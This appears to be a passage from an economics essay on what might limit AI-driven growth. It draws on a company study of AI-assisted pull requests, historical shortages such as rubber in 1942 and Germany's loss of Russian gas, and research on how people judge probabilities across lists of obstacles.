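*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied such software inside a single company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

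| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that a person reviewed with written comments | 39% | 21% |

The company reached its target after ten months. It is uncertain how much of this was due to AI, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1.5-fold by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption and adjusting for changes that affected everyone. If AI also caused some of those shared changes, its true effect lies between this estimate and the full 2.1-fold increase.

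The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's bottleneck was code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The company got round this by letting AI do much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But reversals reveal only obvious mistakes, and code that is hard to maintain or that fails in rare circumstances may not cause trouble for years.

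So human review slowed the work but did not cap it, at least at this company. Pull requests measure activity, so it is unknown whether customers got twice as much value. Heavy users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Developers working in code from before 2022 gained only about 12 percent, compared with 44 percent in newer code.

The two studies differ on why gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that output rose as developers accumulated experience with AI, and that users gained no more than non-users when a better model came out. That comparison was weak, because by 2026 only 36 developers were still working without AI. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply when a better model arrived, and they attribute the rise to the models. The cause matters for forecasts because gains could spread quickly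 if they come mainly from better models, but if they come mainly from experience, each new group of workers will need months to catch up, however good the models are.

#### Organisations and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in its capabilities. Two of them made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so their argument, like Cowen's, is about bottlenecks.

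However, they criticise people who name a bottleneck and stop there. In medicine, for example, they agree that clinical trials limit what AI can achieve more than drug discovery does, but say this should be "only the *starting point* of analysis". The next step is to ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests, and whether regulators could work differently.

The company that He and colleagues studied supports part of their argument. The tools were available to everyone, yet doubling output took ten months, heavy use of them and a new way of reviewing code.

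The best reply is that new companies can build their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower ones, so existing organisations don't all have to change. The much larger gains in newer code fit this, although newer code also uses more modern technology, which may explain the gains instead. Ten months is also short compared with the decades factories took to reorganise around electricity. If most firms could adapt to AI in a year or two, slow adoption would hardly change a forecast for 2040.

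This reply is convincing for competitive industries such as software, but weaker for hospitals, schools and government offices, which new competitors seldom replace and which make up much of Cowen's list. The company in the study was also close to a best case, since it had no limit on spending and its managers wanted the change. The reply matters most for AI companies, because they can automate their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI.

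Researchers could estimate how much organisations slow AI-driven growth by comparing companies founded since 2023 with older ones in the same industry that use the same AI tools. If organisation is the limit, the newer companies should gain much more from the tools.

Adoption is now a bottleneck in software, where the work that follows code-writing holds back releases. The bottleneck is shifting as AI takes over some of that work. The evidence does not show that demand for more software is lacking, or that organisations will keep growth slow for decades.

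## How earlier bottleneck claims turned out

Prices, queues and productivity figures show which limits bind today. People look to history to learn how limits behave over ten or twenty years, but anyone can find a predicted shortage that never happened or an invention that took decades to bring benefits. A fair collection of cases uses only claims that named a limit before the outcome and whose result is now known, and it includes limits that held as well as limits that gave way.

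### Distortions of hindsight

People forget obstacles once somebody has removed them. In the late 1950s, electronics engineers complained of a "tyranny of numbers". An advanced computer needed so many separately wired components that a bad connection somewhere was almost certain. The integrated circuit, which puts the components on a single piece of silicon, solved the problem so completely that few people outside the field have heard of it.

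Histories of transformative technology distort the record the other way. They usually start with technologies that transformed something and leave out those that stalled, which makes it look as though every bottleneck eventually gives way. In 1954, for example, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear plants now supply just under a fifth of American electricity, at an ordinary price. Supersonic passenger flights ended in 2003.

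A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the shortage. It may still have been correct about what would have happened if they hadn't acted.

Of the five cases below, only wheat, rubber and Russian gas fully meet the conditions. In the other two, economists worked out afterwards why factories were slow to exploit electricity and why carmakers couldn't replace Japanese parts in 2011. Both are useful as well-documented examples of limits that held. But all three dated warnings were about shortages that did much less damage than people feared, perhaps because failed predictions make better stories than correct ones. The cases can therefore suggest why some limits hold, but counting them can't show how often limits hold.

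### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The standard account of slow electrification is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. Yet around 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Motors did not supply more than half of that power until about 1920.

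A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many factories had several storeys, which kept the machines close to the engine. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument, says this brought almost no gain. The gain came when each machine got its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order of the work.

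The new factory layout usually required a new building, and an owner whose old one still worked had little reason to pay for it. Fast-growing industries adopted the layout first because they were building new factories anyway.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply after the First World War, and credited the new type of factory. David had calculated in his 1990 article that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. The economy of the 1920s also favoured investment, so electricity probably doesn't deserve all the credit. Some economists doubt that electrification and computerisation have much in common. David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* responded with further evidence for the comparison.

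The limit on electrification for about forty years was the time it took to replace buildings and learn a new way of organising work. Motors and electricity were not scarce for most of that period.

### Wheat and nitrogen

In his September 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the British chemist William Crookes warned of a wheat famine. *The Wheat Problem*, a review of his later book in *Nature*, reports that the number of people who ate wheat had grown from about 370 million in 1870 to more than 500 million. Land suitable for wheat was limited, and Crookes calculated that wheat would be seriously short by 1931 if the population kept growing as before.

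Crookes also named the solution, nitrogen fertiliser, which he thought could raise the average yield from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20. But most of this fertiliser came from deposits in Chile, which he expected to run out, so he urged chemists to find a way to take nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in his laboratory in 1909, and BASF opened the first factory in 1913. Synthetic fertiliser now helps grow food for perhaps half the world's population.

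Crookes's date for a famine, 1931, was wrong mainly because he underestimated the supply of land. By then, farmers in Canada, Australia and Argentina had planted far more land, and tractors were freeing fields that had grown food for horses. Wheat was so plentiful that its price had collapsed, although American yields per acre had hardly changed since 1898. Synthetic ammonia played a smaller part, and fertiliser became essential to feeding the world later, mostly after 1945.

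At the time, The Spectator compared Crookes's speech to the economist William Stanley Jevons's "sensational" 1865 prediction of a coal famine. In 1930 Armstrong, a professor who had heard the speech, called Crookes a "romancer" in *Future Food Supply*. That is unfair, because Crookes was right that the world would need nitrogen from the air, though he was wrong about when the shortage would bind. A sceptic who correctly identifies an obstacle to AI-driven growth could make the same mistake about timing.

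### Rubber after the fall of Singapore

Early in 1942, Japan captured Malaya, Singapore and the Dutch East Indies, which cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber. That September, a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch reported that the country had 578,000 tons in stock and could expect 53,000 more from abroad by the start of 1944. It estimated essential needs over the same period at 842,000 tons, which left a shortfall of 211,000. The committee warned of military and civilian collapse unless the government acted immediately.

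American factories made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941. In 1944 they made more than 700,000 tons, which was more than the natural rubber the country normally used in a year before the war. The government spent about $700 million on plants, and companies shared their patents and research.

German chemists had developed the main type of synthetic rubber around 1930, and German factories were already producing it, so the United States didn't have to invent it during the Second World War. When American plants that would make a key ingredient from oil ran late, other plants made it from grain alcohol. The government also reduced demand for rubber by rationing petrol nationwide and setting a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, largely to save tyres.

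The forecast of collapse was conditional, and the government prevented the collapse by following the committee's advice. The case also shows how fast a new industry can grow under nearly ideal conditions. With known chemistry, public money and the pressure of war, the industry took about two years to build, and heavy truck tyres still needed some natural rubber.

### Car parts in 2011

An earthquake and tsunami struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011, and the country's manufacturing output fell by about 15 percent that month. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar studied the effect on American factories owned by Japanese companies and found that output fell almost in proportion to the factories' imports from Japan. They estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.2 between parts from Japan and parts from elsewhere, and about 0.03 between parts of any kind and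 the factory's own workers and machines. The second estimate is close to zero, which means a factory missing even one cheap part can't make up for it by hiring more people.

A factory that made a large share of the world's control chips for cars, owned by the chipmaker Renesas, was damaged. Designing and testing a replacement chip would have taken too long, so the industry repaired the factory. Up to 2,500 people a day worked on the repairs, many of them from carmakers and other customers, and production restarted on 1 June.

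Substitution was easier further along the supply chain. The only factory in the world that made a certain sparkling paint pigment was also in the damaged region, and Ford stopped taking orders for some black and red vehicles. Nobody had found a replacement for the pigment, but customers could choose another colour, so the shortage hardly affected anyone except buyers who wanted those vehicles.

### Germany without Russian gas

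When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was buying about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia and had no terminal for receiving liquefied gas by ship. Economists, companies and trade unions argued about what would happen if the Russian gas stopped. This case is the best test of the five because both sides published figures in advance.

#### The forecasts

Pessimists expected the damage to spread from one industry to the next. Without gas, glassworks would close and stop supplying medicine bottles, and hospitals would eventually run short of medicines. In March 2022, BASF's chief executive, Martin Brudermüller, asked in an interview whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Michael Hüther, head of an industry-funded research institute, warned that unemployment could rise by 2.5 to 3 million. In *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, Krebs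 (2022) modelled how lost production would spread from gas-intensive factories to the rest of the economy.

A group of nine economists had argued on 7 March that the costs would be substantial but manageable. Two of them later reviewed the outcome with a third author in *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). The other forecasts in the table came from Germany's central bank; the IMK, a research institute funded largely by trade unions; and Prognos, a consultancy working for a business association.

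| Forecast from 2022 | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| The nine economists | 1 to 3% |
| Central bank | 5.1% |
| IMK | 6% |
| Krebs, main scenario | 3.2 to 8% |
| Krebs, severe scenario | 12% |
| Prognos | 12.7% |

The lower end of Krebs's main scenario almost touches the economists' upper limit, so the dispute was narrower than the public argument suggested.

The economists' case rested on the difference between a σ of zero and a σ just above it. Gas accounted for only about 1 percent of German spending. The CES formula, with everything except gas held fixed, gives these losses:

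| σ between gas and everything else | Loss if gas falls by 20% | Loss if gas falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.04 | 4.6% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

If σ is exactly zero, losing a fifth of the gas means losing a fifth of output, however little gas costs. Moll and colleagues emphasise that a σ of only 0.05 reduces that loss to 2.7 percent. But the table also shows that a small change in σ can greatly change the loss. With 30 percent less gas, a σ of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.3 percent, the highest that the economists' models produced, while a σ of 0.04 gives a loss of 15 percent.

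Geerolf (2023), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo*, said the low forecasts were strongly biased towards small effects. In related notes, *The ‘Baqaee-Farhi approach’ and a gas embargo*, he objects that estimates of σ come from ordinary price changes and may not apply to a huge shock. Davidson raises the same objection when sceptics apply factory estimates to an intelligence explosion, but here it counts against the optimists.

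The economists replied to such doubts by arguing that σ is higher for an economy than for a single factory. A glassworks may have no alternative to gas, but its customers can buy glass from abroad, and production can shift to firms that use less gas. In theory, an economy of many firms can have a σ of 1 even if each firm uses its inputs in completely fixed proportions.

They also used a check that doesn't require a value for σ. If an input is a severe bottleneck, a shortage sharply raises its price and its share of national spending. The loss is roughly the average of the shares before and after the shock, multiplied by the logarithmic fall in supply. The economists assumed that imports would fall by 30 percent, a logarithmic fall of 0.36, and that the share would rise from 1.2 to 4.8 percent. The average share is 3 percent, so the loss is about 1 percent. A 12 percent loss would require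 gas to rise to about two thirds of German spending.

#### The outcome

Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Consumption fell by 20 percent overall, with a drop of 26 percent in industry and 17 percent in households. Some of the gas went into storage.

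German output grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, and although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated, it did not collapse. Production in energy-intensive industries, which make up about a sixth of German industry, fell by nearly 20 percent, but production in other industries declined only slightly. If σ had been zero throughout industry, the 26 percent cut in industrial gas use should have reduced all industrial production by about as much.

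BASF illustrates why the damage didn't spread. It cut ammonia production at its main German site and brought in ammonia from its American plant and other suppliers. In April 2022 it had also told investors that the site could keep running on half its usual gas, which was much less alarming than what its chief executive said in an interview. Companies that want a government to protect their supplies have a reason to exaggerate their dependence. What they tell investors, who can lose money on a false alarm, is probably a better guide. For the same reason, what AI companies tell governments when they ask for power and permits is worth comparing with what they tell investors.

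Government support preserved the incentive to save energy. A household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and now faced a price of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour received a credit of €1,040. The credit was based on past consumption, so each kilowatt-hour the household saved still cut its bill by 25 cents. A price cap would have weakened that incentive.

#### Objections

The main objection is that Moll and colleagues use the wrong baseline. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, points out that the cost of a crisis is the gap between actual output and what it would have been without the crisis. Five research institutes had expected a strong recovery from the pandemic, and a year after the invasion output was 4.3 percent below their forecast. Real wages fell by 4 percent in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950.

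Krebs is right about the method. But his 4.3 percent covers every effect of the war, including uncertainty and higher interest rates, and depends on a forecast of unusually fast growth. He also puts the cost of the crisis at €100 billion, or about 2.6 percent of a year's German output, which is within the economists' range. The two figures are compatible if the shortfall in output grew over the year and reached 4.3 percent at the end. Even a loss of 4.3 percent would be far smaller than fixed recipes imply, so the outcome refutes the cascade claim more clearly than it confirms a loss of 1 to 3 percent.

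Other critics credit a mild winter. Heating degree days measure cold by adding up how far each day's temperature falls below a set level. Germany had 2,736 in 2022, compared with about 2,850 expected from the long-term trend. Moll and colleagues estimate that the difference explains 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours saved that year, or 13 percent. Germany also had bad luck, because faults in French nuclear reactors and a drought forced Europe to burn more gas for electricity.

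The objection about imports is more serious. The nine economists had prepared for a 30 percent cut, but extra supplies limited the fall in consumption to 20 percent. At a σ of 0.05, that reduces the loss from 11 percent to 2.7 percent. In a comment published with the paper, the economist James Hamilton argues that the most important reason for the mild outcome was that Germany did not have to adjust alone. Germany survived partly by moving the shortage elsewhere, since it sent much less gas on to its neighbours and Europe attracted shipments from other markets by paying extremely high prices.

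Germany would still have ended the winter with its gas storage about a quarter full if Russian imports had stopped in April 2022 and consumption had been the same. This counts against another claim by critics, that the extra months of Russian gas saved the country. Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours from Russia between April and August 2022, and had 160 terawatt-hours left in storage at the end of the winter.

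Some industrial losses have lasted. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall* reports that output in these industries was 15.2 percent lower in March 2026 than in February 2022. Chemical Processing's *German energy-intensive sectors face job losses amid rising costs* (2026) puts the job losses at about 53,200, or 6.3 percent. These losses are painful for the affected regions, but far fewer than the millions Hüther warned of.

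Total industrial production fell 9.5 percent over the same four years, which implies a drop of roughly 8 percent outside the energy-intensive branches. The gap between the two groups has therefore narrowed since 2023. A slow cascade might explain this, but so might foreign competition or weak demand. The latest figures don't suggest that energy is the main cause. In Destatis' *Production in July 2026* (2026), output in energy-intensive branches was 0.5 percent lower than a year earlier, while output in industry excluding energy and construction was 3.3 percent lower.

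Moll and colleagues acknowledge that their original model left out the job losses that follow when households with high energy bills spend less on other things. Hamilton makes the related point that a formula which keeps all workers and machines employed rules out a recession by assumption. Anyone who uses the CES formula to estimate the effect of a sudden shortage should add a margin for lost spending and jobs.

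### Why some limits held

| Limit | Time to adjust | Known alternative | What had to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory layout | decades | yes | buildings and the organisation of work | held for about 40 years |
| Nitrogen for wheat | 33 years | only in the laboratory | a new industry | did not bind by 1931; later gave way |
| Natural rubber | about 2 years | yes, in production abroad | a new industry | gave way |
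| Japanese parts | weeks | rarely | parts designs and suppliers | held until repairs |
| Russian gas | 4 to 10 months | yes | suppliers, fuels and some products | mostly gave way |

People overcame limits when they had both an alternative and time to expand it, and when users could carry on much as before. Drivers could use synthetic tyres without learning anything new, and fertiliser factories could buy American ammonia. Neither a strong incentive nor a known alternative was enough by itself. Carmakers in 2011 were losing money every day but still could not replace a missing chip within weeks, and factory owners could buy electric motors decades before they got the full benefit.

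By this reasoning, a shortage of electricity for AI resembles the rubber shortage and should cause delays of a few years. Companies know how to build gas turbines, solar farms and batteries and have the money to do it, and a computer works the same whatever the source of its power. Slow adoption in hospitals and government offices looks more like the slow electrification of factories. Clinical trials fit neither pattern well, because for many diseases nobody yet has an alternative to waiting for results.

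The time available for substitution matters most in a software intelligence explosion. If AI research accelerated sharply within a few months, a laboratory that ran short of chips would be in the same position as the carmakers in 2011, because nobody can build a chip factory that quickly. Bottlenecks should therefore bind more tightly in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. AI researchers might reorganise their own work within weeks, as Davidson suggests, but most of the two years it took to build the rubber industry was spent on construction.

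The German case gives optimists less support than the paper's title suggests. An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.05 was enough to protect Germany because gas was a small part of the economy and only a fifth of it disappeared. AI would create the opposite situation, with one input extremely plentiful and the others still scarce. At the same σ, if labour makes up half of costs, unlimited AI labour would raise output by less than 4 percent. Optimists who expect more must assume a much higher σ, and the gas crisis provides no evidence of one.

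Germany could also import what it lacked. One country or company can do that during an AI boom, for example by building data centres abroad. But predictions of explosive growth are about world output, and the world cannot import electricity, chips or skilled builders.

### The argument from steady growth

The broadest historical argument for slow takeoff is that earlier technologies produced no lasting increase in the growth rate. Jones shows that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. AI may not raise the rate either, even if nobody can say in advance what will hold growth back.

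Jones also offers another reading, in which growth would have slowed without these inventions. Each one may have arrived as the gains from its predecessors were running out, and AI could be the next to keep growth at 2 percent. On this reading, nothing limits growth to 2 percent, so a technology whose gains arrived faster than the old ones ran out would raise it.

Steady growth also required ever more research effort, so the 2 percent reflects a rough balance between more research and harder problems. As in Clancy's model, much faster or complete automation could upset that balance. Earlier technologies helped researchers, but people still had to do much of the work. A sceptic can answer that computers took over an enormous amount of scientific calculation without speeding up growth. That is a good reason to doubt that partial automation of research will be enough to speed up growth, but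 it is weak evidence about full automation.

The conclusion also depends on how far back one looks. Before 1700, world output per person grew by a small fraction of 1 percent a year. Someone arguing from that record in 1750 would have ruled out the growth of the next two centuries.

Looking only at acceleration can mislead just as badly. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams studied the doubling of coal production and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. He later predicted that the pace of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but the American economy grew by about 2 percent that year.

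A simple calculation turns the record of steady growth into a probability that the next major technology will raise long-run growth. Suppose that, before looking at any history, someone thinks the share of major technologies that raise long-run growth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. After seeing n technologies that didn't raise it, they should put the probability that the next one will at 1/(n + 2). Jones's four examples give 1 in 6, or 17 percent, close to the 20 percent implied by Moll's bet with MacAskill. With ten examples, the probability falls to 8 percent.

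The history doesn't determine how many earlier technologies to count, so a sceptic can lower the probability by adding the telephone and the railway, just as he can lengthen a list of bottlenecks. The calculation also assumes that AI is the same kind of technology as the others. That is reasonable for AI that assists researchers, but it may not hold for AI that does research without them, which no earlier technology could do.

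## How to add up a long list of possible obstacles

A list of obstacles is at least as strong as its strongest item. In their 2023 Gradient essay, Ramani and Wang go further and say that the hurdles to AI-driven growth are "stronger together than they are apart", because they argue AI must transform every essential sector and every step of innovation. How much each extra item adds depends on how the items combine, which people who write such lists seldom specify.

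### Shared causes

Suppose fast growth requires AI to overcome ten obstacles, and it has an 80 percent chance of overcoming each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of overcoming all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If AI would overcome either all of them or none, perhaps because cheap robots would remove every one, the chance is 80 percent.

The obstacles on a real list are usually partly correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes good at physical work, and that each of ten obstacles has a 96 percent chance of giving way if it does and a 64 percent chance if it doesn't. Each obstacle then has an 80 percent chance overall. If the obstacles are otherwise independent, the chance that all ten give way is 34 percent.

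| Obstacles | Independent | Partly shared cause | Stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 34% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 22% | 80% |

When obstacles share a cause, progress on some is evidence about the rest. In the middle column, someone who learned that ten obstacles had been overcome could be 98 percent sure that AI was good at physical work. That would raise the chance of overcoming an eleventh from 80 to 95 percent.

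The same arithmetic applies to workarounds. If an obstacle has ten independent workarounds, each with a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. If all ten depend on cheap robots, that chance can be as low as 20 percent. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of alternative routes can make almost anything look likely.

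### Delays in sequence and in parallel

Some obstacles would only postpone growth, while others would shrink the gain, cap it or stop growth from accelerating. Delays are the easiest to add up. Ten delays that average two years each take 20 years in total if each begins when the previous one ends. If they all run at the same time, the total delay is only as long as the longest one.

The length of the longest delay depends on how much the delays vary. If each lasts exactly two years, so does the wait. A common way to model uncertain waits is the exponential distribution, in which a delay is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has already lasted. With ten independent delays of this kind, the first to end takes 2/10 of a year on average, the next takes another 2/9, and so on until the last, which takes another two years:

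2 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 5.9 years

An eleventh delay adds 2/11 of a year, or about 0.2. Even a hundred delays would average only 10.4 years.

This result depends on extremely long delays being very rare. Under a Pareto distribution, where the chance that a delay exceeds t years is (0.67/t)^1.5, the average delay is still two years and the median is just over one year, but about one in 160 delays lasts more than twenty years. When ten such delays run in parallel, the longest averages 8.4 years. Adding an eleventh raises that average by 0.5 years, and with a hundred delays it reaches almost 39 years.

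Some delays that look parallel may have to happen one after another. A data centre can't open without a grid connection, and the utility may need a new transformer before it can provide one. If the ten exponential delays form five such pairs, the average wait rises from 5.9 years to 7.6. Projects that need the same electricians can also end up waiting for each other. Money can sometimes let steps overlap that would otherwise happen in sequence, as when governments paid Moderna to prepare for production during its early trials.

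A hard ceiling is a delay that never ends, so it can't be averaged with the other delays. If each of ten obstacles has an independent 2 percent chance of being permanent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is. A forecaster should report that chance separately from the expected delay.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

In a prominent 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders named ten steps necessary for transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, then multiplied the estimates together.

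| Step | Estimate in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | largely overtaken for computer work, open for physical work |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | overtaken where a computer can check the results |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | overtaken for much programming |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | open |
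| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | under way |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | none so far |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | none so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | none so far |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | none so far |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | none so far |

The product is 0.4 percent. Much of the pessimism comes from the first three steps, which together have a chance of less than 4 percent. Events since then have made the estimates for these steps the most outdated.

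Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could learn from many attempts at once instead of one after another. AI companies now train their leading models on huge numbers of parallel attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Learning from the physical world remains harder, as they expected. One of them gave the example of an AI system learning to teach children to swim.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave running costs the lowest estimate because they thought computing had to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed the brain does far less computing and put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. AI already does a good deal of programming for less than $25 per hour of equivalent human work, which supports the lower cost estimate for such work.

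Ramani and Wang's evidence on robots and vehicles is also dated. They quote the statement that "we've comprehensively failed to make AI walkers, AI drivers, or AI radiologists". Robots now walk well and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, although hospitals still employ radiologists.

If the first three steps were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the product would rise from 0.4 to 10 percent. That overstates the progress on those steps, because none of them is complete for physical work. But success on them would probably also make robots and chip factories more likely. The chance of avoiding all five derailments has changed much less. It was 38 percent over twenty years, and if the yearly risk is constant, three years without a derailment raise it to only 44 percent for the remaining seventeen.

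### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some forecasters distrust long products of this kind, largely because of *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Its main example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, which multiplied to about 2 percent. Trump had passed four stages by the following March. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied 74 percent, and Trump won the nomination.

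Yudkowsky blames three habits. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had succeeded, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and avoid extreme probabilities. Because of the third habit, adding stages can push the combined probability towards zero. A forecaster who never gives a stage more than 90 percent cannot give ten stages a combined chance of more than 35 percent, even if all ten are nearly certain.

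Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely. He wanted to see more examples of how such estimates turn out before anybody called the method a fallacy. This is a fair request, because one surprising election is weak evidence about the method.

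Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a similar defence. They agree that AI progress, running costs and chip production are "massively correlated", and say that their figure of 46 percent for chips and power would be much lower if it didn't assume success in the earlier steps. This method is mathematically valid, because the chance that A and B both happen always equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, however closely the two are related. Multiplying many steps together gives a wrong answer only if the conditional estimates are wrong or some of the steps aren't necessary.

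Critics found examples of both problems. The 30 percent chance of derailment by war rests mainly on a conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. But that step applies only if the world has already expanded chip production massively, so Taiwan would probably matter less by then. One of the two forecasters called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on where chips are made today.

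In a long reply to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that progress in one area can make up for a lack of it in another. Suppose five independent quantities each follow a bell curve. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Using conditional probabilities doesn't resolve this objection, because they account for correlation but not substitution. But the critic conceded that the step on running costs already allowed for software much more efficient than the brain.

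The list also includes five events that could derail progress but none that could rescue it, such as an international race or an investment boom. Another critic added three such events with a 5 percent chance each, which raised the total from 0.4 to about 14 percent. This generously assumes that any one of them would be enough to produce transformative AGI by 2043, but even at 1 percent each, they would raise the total to about 3 percent. One of the two forecasters agreed that including such events would give much higher numbers and called it "very reasonable".

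Some outcomes do require many steps, so Yudkowsky goes too far in advising against this style of reasoning altogether. But small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If each of ten estimates is too low by a tenth, their product is too low by about two thirds. A forecaster can check for this by imagining that the first five steps have succeeded and making a fresh forecast of the rest. If the result is much higher than the product of the remaining estimates, those estimates did not properly account for the earlier successes.

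### How lists change people's judgement

Most people who read a list of obstacles form an impression instead of multiplying the probabilities, and experiments show that this impression depends on how detailed the list is.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, with a last branch for all other problems. People who saw the full tree assigned 8 percent of failures to that last branch. A second group saw a tree that lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Moving those failures to the last branch would have raised its share to 47 percent, but this group assigned it only 14 percent.

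Experienced mechanics did better but still gave the last branch 22 percent when the full tree implied 44. Russo and Kolzow, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested several explanations and found that a major cause is that people don't think of the missing problems. So someone who reads a short list of obstacles to AI-driven growth will probably underestimate what it leaves out.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two, although adding detail within branches had little effect. A sceptic who lists drug approval, planning permission and professional licensing as three obstacles may therefore create more doubt than one who lists "regulation", even if both mean the same rules.

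*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In one of its experiments, people estimated a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73 percent.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them judged the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50 percent on average. The other half had a list that also included appendicitis and two other diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, and put gastroenteritis at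 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

These differences don't show whether the long list or the short one gives the better answer. In the car experiment, for instance, the comparison was with other people's guesses and not with records of actual breakdowns. Another of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments comes closer to an answer. They asked 52 doctors about a patient who had suffered a heart attack, and each doctor judged only one of four possible outcomes:

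| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

The patient must have exactly one of these outcomes, but the estimates add up to 164 percent. All four estimates were higher than the frequencies in published studies. In this case, spelling out a possibility made people give it too much weight.

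Listing specific possibilities can also make an outcome seem less likely. Wisniewski and colleagues found that naming atypical members of a category lowered its judged probability. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told people that they had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from flea bites. Some participants also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that could transmit it, and others saw the same list with a probability for each, such as 8 percent. Across their experiments, showing the separate probabilities made the outcome seem less likely, even though participants knew the total.

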